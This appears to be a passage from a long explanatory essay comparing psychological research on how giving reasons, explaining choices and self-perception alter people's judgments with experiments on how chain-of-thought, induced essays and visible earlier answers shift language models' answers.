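The best-known experiment of this kind, Wilson and Schooler's (1991) *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, each student tasted five jams that the experts had rated from good to poor. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The students' ranking of the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking in the group that wrote about their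 degree, but 0.11, or almost no relationship, in the group that wrote about the jams.

Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when 243 students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices further from expert opinion. So did students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course, apparently because the exercise made the courses seem more alike.

Students who disagreed with experts about jam might still have enjoyed the jam they preferred, in which case giving reasons did them no harm. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) addressed this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* by letting people take their choice home. They showed 43 women five posters: two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or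 disliked each poster, and the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, picked one to keep.

In the control group, 20 of the 21 women (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons. An experimenter phoned the women about 25 days later to ask whether they had hung the poster and planned to keep it, and how much they liked it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardised scale, compared with +0.26 for the control group. On the day they chose, they had rated their posters at least as highly as the control group did.

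### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues think people often can't say exactly why they like something. In their view, people who try come up with reasons that sound plausible and are easy to express, then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. What the women wrote fits this explanation. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the paintings, which the control group strongly preferred, the averages were 1.59 and 1.20. The attitude expressed in a woman's reasons correlated with her later ratings at 0.93 on average.

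Some of that agreement could come from a wish to look consistent, an objection the MIT Press Reader raises against the jam experiment. This is less of a concern here, because the women were told nobody would collect their reasons, and the experimenter dropped them in a bin before the women rated anything.

A small calculation shows how this could change a choice. Suppose a woman judges posters on their mood, which is hard to describe, and their humour, which is easy to describe. With invented marks out of ten, the Monet gets 9 for mood and 2 for humour, and the cat gets 3 and 8. If she normally gives mood 80% of the weight, then

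$$\text{Monet} = 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 2 = 7.6 \qquad \text{Cat} = 0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 8 = 4.0$$

If writing down reasons cuts the weight on mood to 30%, then

$$\text{Monet} = 0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.1 \qquad \text{Cat} = 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 8 = 6.5$$

She takes the cat poster home, although her opinion of each poster's mood and humour hasn't changed. Over the next few weeks she forgets her reasons, a poster's mood again matters as much to her as it usually does, and she wishes she had chosen the Monet.

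On this account, the women had a settled way of judging posters, and giving reasons displaced it for a while. In the anchoring experiments, by contrast, people seemed to have no settled price to go back to. One person can therefore have both a stored preference and a constructed one, and an experimenter may get either, depending on whether she asks for reasons. A model would return to its earlier judgment immediately. When asked again in a new context, without the trace, it has the same probability of giving each direct answer as before.

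Women who gave reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied on average (−0.10) than women in the control group who took one (0.23). This fits less well with the account that giving reasons causes regret by changing people's choices, since the two sets of women should then have been equally satisfied. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons like this, because the groups were small and self-selected.

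Giving reasons also shifted the ratings of women who had taken few art courses much more than those of women who had taken more, although with only 35 women in the analysis, this difference was not conclusive. Wilson and colleagues explain the difference by the consistency of people's beliefs. If nearly everything someone believes about a painting is favourable, it hardly matters which beliefs she writes down. They also expect giving reasons to have little effect for something like a can opener, because the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. If the consistency explanation also applies to models, reasoning should hardly change a model's answer when almost all the considerations it could write down favour the same answer.

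Another weakness of the jam experiment is that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they were partly describing memories, and the flavours may have become hard to tell apart. According to a footnote cited in the MIT Press Reader, five participants instead wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam. They agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

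### Describing a face before recognising it

In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler had reported that describing a face could similarly impair memory of it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. People watched a video of a bank robbery, and some of them then wrote a description of the robber. In one of the experiments, those who wrote a description were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than people who had listed American states and their capitals.

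Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report* (2014). Because of an error in the protocol, participants described the robber straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the lineup. Describing him lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. Twenty-two of the laboratories then ran the intended order, with the crossword first and the description just before the lineup. Correct identifications fell by 16 percentage points, with a drop in every laboratory.

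The effect is therefore real, but its cause is uncertain. Among people who failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were less likely to pick an innocent face and more likely to say that he wasn't there. Describing a face may just make people more reluctant to pick anyone. *Why do words hurt* discusses this explanation and two others, that the content of the description interferes with the memory and that describing shifts people into a less suitable way of processing faces. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found the effect in a control group of 70 people but not in 61 people who lack mental imagery, which perhaps suggests that it comes from a conflict between words and images.

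A model's reasoning trace comes immediately before its answer, the order that produced the larger effect in people.

### Is a reasoning trace more like thinking aloud or explaining?

Putting thoughts into words doesn't always alter them. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between thinking aloud and explaining. Someone who thinks aloud says whatever is already going through her mind as she works on a problem. They argued that this may slow her down but otherwise changes her performance little. If an experimenter asks her to explain what she is doing, she has to look for information she would otherwise have ignored, and this can change what she does next. Newell and Shanks (2014) cite this work in *Unconscious influences on decision making* and recommend testing what people are aware of while they make a decision, provided the test doesn't influence the decision.

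The jam and poster experiments asked for explanations, so we would expect an effect based on Ericsson and Simon's distinction between explaining and thinking aloud. A reasoning trace often reads more like thinking aloud, with false starts and second thoughts. But a person keeps thinking when she stops talking, whereas a model with reasoning switched off loses the text and whatever it would have computed from it. For long multiplication, which GPT-4 could hardly do without writing out the steps, the trace is therefore closer to working on paper than to explaining or thinking aloud.

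When a model can already answer a question directly, such as which of two posters is better, asking it for reasons first resembles the explaining condition. The model has to produce considerations it didn't need, and its answer then depends on them. The resemblance is weaker for models trained to write a trace before almost every answer, because answering directly is unusual for them.

### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

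Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used research like this to predict where chain-of-thought would make models perform worse. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that deliberating or putting things into words hurts people's performance. They expected chain-of-thought to hurt models only on tasks where the cause of the human difficulty, such as the limits of language, also applied to models. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are now better evidence of how reasoning can go wrong than of what models can do.

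On three tasks, Liu and colleagues predicted that reasoning would do harm. In the first, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules, and had to say whether a new string followed them too. In the second, it saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates. In the third, it learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, going through the list up to 15 times and finding out after each guess whether it was right. For three of the models, the results without and with chain-of-thought were:

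| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Faces, accuracy | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Vehicles, passes through the list | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report on the letter strings, 36.3 points, compares two different models. On a subset of the problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o without reasoning scored 94.0%. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points with reasoning is a cleaner measure.

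In the face task, all five candidates fitted the same description on seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair length, so a trace listing these features would not have helped tell them apart. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower with chain-of-thought. However, the two weakest scored below the 20% expected from guessing even without it, and the drop for one of them could be noise.

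The vehicle task is the most similar to the poster study. A rule based on one feature gave the right category for 80% of the vehicles. But each vehicle also had its own colour, so a model could get every one right by remembering which colour went with which category. Without reasoning, GPT-4o typically had a perfect score by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it levelled off at about eight out of ten, the score the rule alone would give, even though its context by then contained the correct category of every vehicle. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning biased the model towards the rule and away from the answers it had already seen. Similarly, the women in the poster study seem to have given too much weight to whatever was easy to state.

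### The three tasks on which models were expected to differ

Liu and colleagues argued that the human difficulty didn't carry over to models in the other three tasks. One was a logic task, in which people become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first explain how both could be true. On its two larger sets of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from just over 50%, the level expected from guessing, to about 94% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues point out that reasoning can't much lower the accuracy of a model that is only guessing. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which started higher, lost between 4 and 8 points on the same questions.

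Another task was to judge how much water to put in a glass so that the water would reach the rim at the same tilt as in a second glass. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Models have no experience of tilting glasses to draw on, and reasoning before answering didn't reliably change their scores, which were mostly around 40% with four options.

The last task was to pick the best of four apartments from a long list of their good and bad points. In the original experiment, people saw 48 statements for one second each, and those who then did something else chose better than those who deliberated. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human memory, which a model does not share because it can look back at every statement in its context. When one apartment was clearly the best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95%.

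People may not have this weakness in the first place, though. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues reviewed the evidence that distraction improves such choices and ran a large replication (*On making the right choice*, 2015). According to the MIT Press Reader, about 60% of participants chose the best option whether they deliberated or not.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects on these three tasks. In the version they published in 2025, they called the effects mixed, with some negative, which describes the logic results better. They also accept that people and models may have differed because adapting the tasks for models removed whatever made deliberation harmful.

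### A letter, a sentence or some mathematics

Most of those tasks have a correct answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) studied choices between gambles, which are partly a matter of taste, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. They gave 20 models three such pairs, framed as gains and as losses, and showed them either the odds or a list of past payoffs. Each model had to reply with only the letter of its choice, or with the letter and either one brief sentence of explanation or a brief mathematical explanation.

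Ge and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the higher average payoff. This agent would take the 80% chance of 5,000, which is worth 4,000 on average. Conversational models (those without special training in mathematical reasoning) mostly moved closer to this agent when they had to explain their choice in a sentence. When they had to explain it with mathematics instead, they often moved part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, moving further from the agent with either kind of explanation. Ge and colleagues suggest that asking such models for mathematics may make them wordier without making them better at mathematics.

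Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost the same way whatever explanation they had to give. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models. The other two, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think, changed their choices noticeably only when they had to explain mathematically.

The prompts asked for "your choice with 'A' or 'B' plus one brief sentence". As with Madur's prompt, a model that followed this order gave its answer first, so the request for a sentence could have affected its choice, but the sentence itself could not. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it. The order may also account for the stability of the reasoning models. If they had already reasoned before writing the letter in all three conditions, a sentence afterwards would add little.

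Moving towards the imaginary agent isn't necessarily an improvement either. Someone who takes the certain 3,500 gives up 500 on average to avoid a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, and many sensible people would do the same.

### Why the new answer may be better or worse

Reasoning can change a model's answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the letter strings fell by 23.1 points, so at least 23.1% of its answers must have changed. But a nearly unchanged score doesn't show that the answers stayed the same. On the water glasses, GPT-4o went from 38% to 40% on 100 problems, and dozens of answers could have changed in ways that cancelled out.

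It is harder to show that the content of the reasoning was responsible. Liu and colleagues compared prompts rather than swapping one reasoning trace for another, so the extra text or the instruction to reason might have caused some of the drop in performance. The vehicle task gives the best evidence about content, because GPT-4o's score levelled off at about what following the rule would produce.

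Whether the new answer is better seems to depend on how well words capture what matters. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that explicit reasoning made people's judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Similarly, reasoning helped GPT-4o spot contradictions, where the relevant facts are already in words, but made it worse at recognizing faces, where a description leaves out most of what distinguishes one person from another.

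Researchers could judge the new answers against experts' opinions in the jam study and by a phone call three weeks later in the poster study, but the school bus question has no such standard. A model that writes a page of reasoning will probably say more about the price of new buses, which is a number, than about parents' unease over the old ones. If that changes its answer from "replace" to "keep", whether the new answer is better depends on how much weight the parents' unease deserved.

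## Do people and models work out what they think from what they have already said?

The women who wrote down reasons for liking a poster seem to have adopted whatever attitude those reasons implied. The psychologist Daryl Bem had already proposed a general explanation, self-perception theory, in 1967 and 1972. According to this theory, people sometimes learn their own attitudes as an outside observer would, from what they have said and done. Suppose a resident of the town with the ageing school buses has no clear view about them but remembers speaking up for new ones at a meeting. She may conclude that she must be in favour of new buses.

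According to Bem, people infer an attitude from their behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in *An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework*). He also held that they consider the circumstances. If the resident spoke up because her boss sells buses and told her to, she can infer little about her own opinion from what she said.

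The question for a language model is whether it can likewise infer what it thinks from a sentence early in its reasoning trace. The sentence may influence the answer by raising a relevant consideration, as any text can. Self-perception would be a further influence, with the model also treating the sentence as evidence of which side it is on.

### One dollar or twenty

Bem was responding to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs and may relieve it by changing the belief. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students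 who had not told anyone the tasks were enjoyable, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but a student who lied for $1 had no such excuse, felt uncomfortable, and decided the tasks hadn't been so bad. Psychologists call this design "induced compliance", because the experimenter gets people to act against their attitudes and then measures the attitudes again.

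Bem explained the same result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. Someone who hears a man praise a task for $20 will think he did it for the money, but if he was paid only $1, they will think he probably liked the task. The students may have reasoned about themselves in the same way. When Bem described the experiment to other people and asked them to guess the man's attitude, their guesses followed the same pattern as the students' ratings. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) trace much of self-perception theory to the controversy over this reinterpretation.

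Dissonance theory and self-perception theory are hard to separate because both predict that attitudes will move towards behaviour. Greenwald (1975) discusses one attempt to separate them, in which the experimenter first reminds people of their original attitude. Dissonance theorists expected the reminder to increase attitude change by making the conflict more obvious. Self-perception theorists expected it to reduce the change, since people who are aware of their attitude don't need to infer it. Greenwald doubted that tests of this kind could settle the dispute.

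Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) concluded that self-perception theory and dissonance theory were right about different cases. They had students write essays supporting either a position somewhat more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, or one they would normally reject. Some students could blame any tension they felt on the small booths they were sitting in. This excuse removed the attitude change after essays for positions the students rejected, which suggests that discomfort had caused it. It made no difference after essays for acceptable positions. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which is about how people's avatars influence them, reports that psychologists came to accept that self-perception theory applies when people's inner states are vague and dissonance theory applies when an action clearly contradicts a belief.

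Self-perception is easier to apply to a language model than dissonance, because it requires only that the model use its earlier text as information, while dissonance requires something that functions like discomfort. The natural counterpart to Bem's condition that internal cues be weak is a question on which the model's direct answers are nearly evenly split.

### Does it matter whether people choose?

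Both theories predict that attitudes will change more when people think they acted freely. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. In most laboratories, students wrote an essay in favour of raising tuition fees at their own university. The experimenters reminded some students that writing the essay was voluntary and told others to write it. A control group suggested other topics for the university to look into, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

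Students who argued for higher fees became more favourable to them than the control group, but those with a choice changed no more than those without one. Vaidis and colleagues had based their design on a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group, which reported an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 2.40. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and it is usually around 0.3 to 0.4 in social psychology.

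Eddie Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who works on dissonance, defends the role of choice in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). He points out that even students in the no-choice group felt they had a fair amount of choice, so comparing the two groups was a weak test. Two reanalyses of the data also found more attitude change among students who felt freer. This second argument is less convincing, because the experimenters didn't assign those feelings. A student who was already half persuaded that fees should rise might feel freer about writing the essay and also change their attitude more afterwards.

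The effect of the essay itself doesn't establish self-perception either. To write in favour of higher fees, a student has to think of arguments for them, some of which may be good. She could change her mind because of those arguments, without inferring anything from the fact that she wrote them. The experiments on models have the same ambiguity.

### How ratings can move when attitudes do not

In another common design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate several items, make a real choice between two they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. Chen and Risen (2010) showed that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's attitude changed.

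Suppose two mugs are worth 5.5 and 4.5 to someone. Her first ratings are slightly off, and she gives both mugs a 5. Offered one to keep, she takes the mug she really does like more. She then rates them again, this time accurately. The chosen mug has risen from 5 to 5.5 and the rejected one has fallen from 5 to 4.5, so the total spread is

$$(5.5 - 5) + (5 - 4.5) = 1$$

She appears to have talked herself into her choice, though she likes each mug exactly as much as she did at the start.

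Random errors in the ratings don't cancel out here, as they normally would, because the experimenter sorts the mugs by her choice, and that choice carries information about her liking that the first ratings missed. Even an imperfect guide to her liking is enough to produce a spread. If people in her position take the better mug 80% of the time, the average spread is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

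An experimenter can measure this artefact by having another group rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice can't have affected either rating, but Chen and Risen found that their ratings also spread apart in favour of whatever they went on to choose. Only spreading beyond that amount is evidence that choosing changes attitudes.

Another solution is to have people choose blind, so that their choice reveals nothing about their existing preferences. *Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood* describes an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations before and after such a choice. Their ratings still changed, but only if they believed they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer chose. So Chen and Risen's artefact probably explains some of the older results but not the whole phenomenon.

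Induced compliance mostly avoids the problem, because the experimenter decides who writes which essay.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried induced compliance on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first experiment, the model wrote 50 positive essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 negative ones, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. Lehr and colleagues then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" in what they said was an unrelated task. It rated Putin on four questions, such as his overall leadership and his economic effectiveness. The ratings still moved toward the essay's position, with an effect size of 2.16 for positive essays and 1.80 for negative ones, each compared with the control.

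Positive text might simply lead to more positive text, so Lehr and colleagues ran a second experiment with 900 conversations. Half the prompts demanded a particular essay. The other half told the model it could "freely choose" which to write, but that one kind would be more useful because the researchers already had enough of the other. The averages below are in standard deviations from the overall mean, with effect sizes relative to the control in brackets.

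| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.846 (*d* = 2.01) | 1.241 (*d* = 2.75) |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.913 (*d* = 1.37) | −1.081 (*d* = 1.83) |

Relative to the control, a positive essay raised the ratings by 0.946 without the appearance of choice and by 1.236 with it. A negative essay lowered them by 0.813 and 1.086, respectively. The appearance of choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions.

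It is misleading to compare these effect sizes with the far smaller ones from experiments on people, because Cohen's *d* divides the difference between group averages by the spread of ratings within each group. Students differ in politics and temperament, but all 150 conversations in a GPT-4o group are with the same model. Its ratings therefore vary less, and the same shift in opinion produces a larger *d*.

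Better essays are unlikely to explain why the model's views of Putin shifted more when it had a choice. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and for positivity towards Putin, and adjusting for those ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. Still, four ratings can't capture every difference between two essays. It would be more decisive to swap the essays, so that an essay the model wrote under orders followed the prompt that offered a choice.

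Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, but they deny that their results are evidence about consciousness. The results for the negative essays fit Bem's theory better than Festinger's. GPT-4o's usual view of Putin is probably unfavourable. If so, a negative essay doesn't contradict that view and should cause no dissonance, yet it moved the ratings nearly as far as a positive essay did. Bem's theory can account for this, because an observer who read a negative essay would still infer a negative attitude from it.

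### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that none of this requires a self. They repeated the first experiment three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. They ran the conversations through the chat website, then through OpenAI's programming interface, and finally as one long message with labels showing who had written what. The ratings followed the essay's position in every case, even when the model had written none of it.

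This shows that reading an essay can move GPT-4o's ratings a long way, without any inference from its own behaviour. But Cummins and colleagues varied authorship and not choice, so their experiments don't test the effect of choice, which Lehr and colleagues thought was the most important part of the result. Cummins and colleagues address choice only by argument. They say that everything a model responds to is in its context, so a "context effect" can't be a rival to some other explanation. And since small changes of wording often have large and arbitrary effects on models, a difference between two prompts is weak evidence for a self.

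Self-perception in a model would have to be an effect of context, so the useful question is which features of the context matter. An experimenter could write several dozen prompts that offer a choice and several dozen that don't, with as little shared wording as possible. If the ratings shifted more after nearly all of the prompts that offered a choice than after those that didn't, an accident of phrasing would be an unlikely cause.

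In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating the model as a person and point out that they had described its behaviour as mimicry. They also present new data that, they argue, invalidate Cummins and colleagues' evidence. Both sides accept that GPT-4o's ratings follow the essay and that this implies nothing about sentience. They disagree about whether "sense of self" is a helpful description of a model whose answers depend on who apparently chose the essay.

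Harmon-Jones, who also co-wrote *Kernels of Selfhood*, suggests that GPT's sensitivity to choice may be the best proof that people have the same sensitivity, because GPT learned its habits from human text. But psychology textbooks have described dissonance experiments for decades, and nearly all of them report that choice increases attitude change. A model could have learned the effect from those descriptions even if people don't show it. The large human replication, which found no effect of choice, makes this explanation harder to dismiss.

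### A model that can see its first answer

An essay contains many claims, so it is hard to separate the effect of its content from the effect of who wrote it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a single letter as the model's earlier statement. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose a city's latitude from two options, a and b. In a second message, they passed on advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half the trials, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

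Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Most of this difference came from trials with opposing advice, where it switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With blank advice, it never switched when the answer was visible and, judging from the overall averages, switched about 12% of the time when it was hidden.

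Showing the model the letter of its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the letter contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the scores the model gave the two options. Extra confidence in an option because one has already chosen it is called choice-supportive bias.

Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply to this comparison. The model's first answer does reveal which way it was already leaning, as a choice between mugs reveals what someone likes, but that leaning is the same whether the answer is then hidden or left visible. In the trials with blank advice, Gemma gave the same answer again about 88% of the time when its first answer was hidden, which reflects its existing leaning, and 100% of the time when it was visible. Only seeing its first answer can account for the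 extra 12 points. An experimenter can't hide a person's answer from her in this way, because she will remember what she said a moment ago, but a model has no record of its answer once someone deletes it from the context.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it was still using the question. They also tested whether the bias arose because a visible answer had an advantage over facts that the model had to recall from training. When they invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, the bias was about as large as before.

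In the experiment most relevant to self-perception, Kumaran and colleagues changed only the supposed source of the first answer, telling Gemma that it came from a different model of similar size. Gemma's bias towards the first answer disappeared. It departed from that answer in 31.3% of trials when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference. This resembles the experiment on holiday destinations, in which people's liking for a destination changed only if they thought they had made the choice themselves.

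Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, but it may simply reflect a pattern in the text that models learn from. In that text, a speaker who has just said "b" usually says "b" again when asked to confirm, while two different speakers often disagree. A model that had learned this pattern would behave just as Gemma did. On either explanation, the model treats an answer differently when the context presents it as its own, which the experiments with supplied essays might have led us to doubt. An essay can change a rating through its content, whoever wrote it, but a single letter has almost no content, so the label saying whose answer it is may matter more.

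These results partly support Bem's condition about weak cues. When the advice was blank, Gemma switched more often the less confident it had been at first if its answer was hidden, but never switched if its answer was visible. Seeing its answer therefore made the most difference when its own leaning was weakest. This is partly unavoidable, because seeing the answer can't prevent a switch that wouldn't have happened anyway.

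Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. If it knew that its adviser was right 60% of the time, it should have switched only when its confidence in its first answer was below 0.60. With that answer hidden, it mostly switched unless its confidence was above about 0.92. Even advice with 50% accuracy, which is worthless when there are two options, usually changed its answer if its confidence was below 0.77. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by close to the right amount. A model can therefore keep an answer because it appears in the context, but it can also switch too easily when the context includes a contrary statement.

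GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when they could see those answers. All of these models are now old, and the size of the bias may differ in current ones.

### An early sentence in a reasoning trace

Suppose a model reasons about the school buses, and its second sentence is "My first instinct is to keep them." The sentence adds no facts about the buses or the budget, but it is now in the model's context, in the model's own voice, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. If the model treats this sentence as Gemma treated the visible letter, "keep" becomes more likely.

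The sentence may be there by chance. Say the model is evenly balanced, so that half its traces open with a leaning towards keeping the buses and half with a leaning towards replacing them. Say also that the final answer agrees with the opening 80% of the time. Over many traces, the probability of "keep" is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

This is the same as if the opening had no influence, so a researcher who counted only final answers would miss the effect.

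Across many different questions, a trace's opening and answer may agree only because both reflect a leaning the model already had, much as the mug ratings spread apart without any change of attitude. Repeating one question removes this problem, because the openings then differ only because of random sampling. If traces with different openings also reach different answers, the opening text caused the difference.

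That is still not self-perception. A trace that opens with "keep" may go on to list the costs of new buses, and those costs may decide the answer. In the hiring experiments by Macar and colleagues, traces that called the candidate overqualified led to more refusals, but "overqualified" is both a reason to refuse and a sign of the model's view.

There is separate evidence that models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all five sets of answers to process. They measured the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token:

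$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token *v*. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was larger in larger models and essentially absent in the smallest ones. It was also absent in models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

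This counts against the claim by Cummins and colleagues that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's. But being surer of the next word is different from being surer of an opinion. A model's own text is made up of words it found likely, and Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. A model could continue its own essay fluently and still reject its conclusion.

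Neither these measurements nor Kumaran and colleagues' experiments show that a model draws conclusions about its own views partway through a reasoning trace. Kumaran and colleagues put the first and final answers in separate turns of a conversation and told the model whose answer the first one was. A reasoning trace has no such label. It also contains many sentences that the model later rejects, and models trained to reason may have learned to give early guesses little weight.

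An experimenter could test this idea by stopping the model's traces on the bus question after the first few sentences and replacing one sentence with "I lean towards keeping the buses", "A consultant leans towards keeping the buses", or a neutral sentence of the same length. The model would then finish each version many times. If the consultant sentence shifted the final answer as much as the "I" sentence, the effect would be ordinary influence from text. If the "I" sentence shifted it more, mainly on questions where direct answers were close to evenly split, the result would match the pattern Bem described. The rest of each opening should come from the model's own samples, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models can report when someone else has written the start of their response.

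## What happens when a choice is secretly swapped for the one not made?

If people partly learn their attitudes from what they have said and done, as Bem proposed, then false information about what they did should mislead them. Psychologists test this by letting someone choose between two options, secretly handing her the one she rejected, and asking why she chose it. Many people don't mention the swap and explain a choice they never made. Choice blindness is the failure to notice the swap. These explanations are a kind of confabulation, a sincere but false or ungrounded account of one's reasons.

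### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card with the opposite face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, he laid the photographs down and slid the card behind the chosen one across the table, using his sleeve to cover the chosen photograph. The participant picked up the face she had rejected, and he asked her why she had chosen it.

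The experimenters excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked because it was performed badly, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and explained the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed something could pick out the faces that might have been swapped. Including these later detections raised the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

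Independent raters found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Some people praised features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others praised features that only the original face had, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn, so the swap didn't always erase what had first attracted them. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if their choice had been swapped.

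Explanations of swapped choices sound the same as ordinary explanations, so a listener can't tell from a fluent, specific explanation whether the speaker made the choice she is explaining. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility, based on this similarity, that ordinary explanations are confabulated too. The similarity alone doesn't show this, because a person may know something about a choice she made that she doesn't know about a swapped one.

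### Reversed opinions

People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same idea on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, revealing the same statements with two reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

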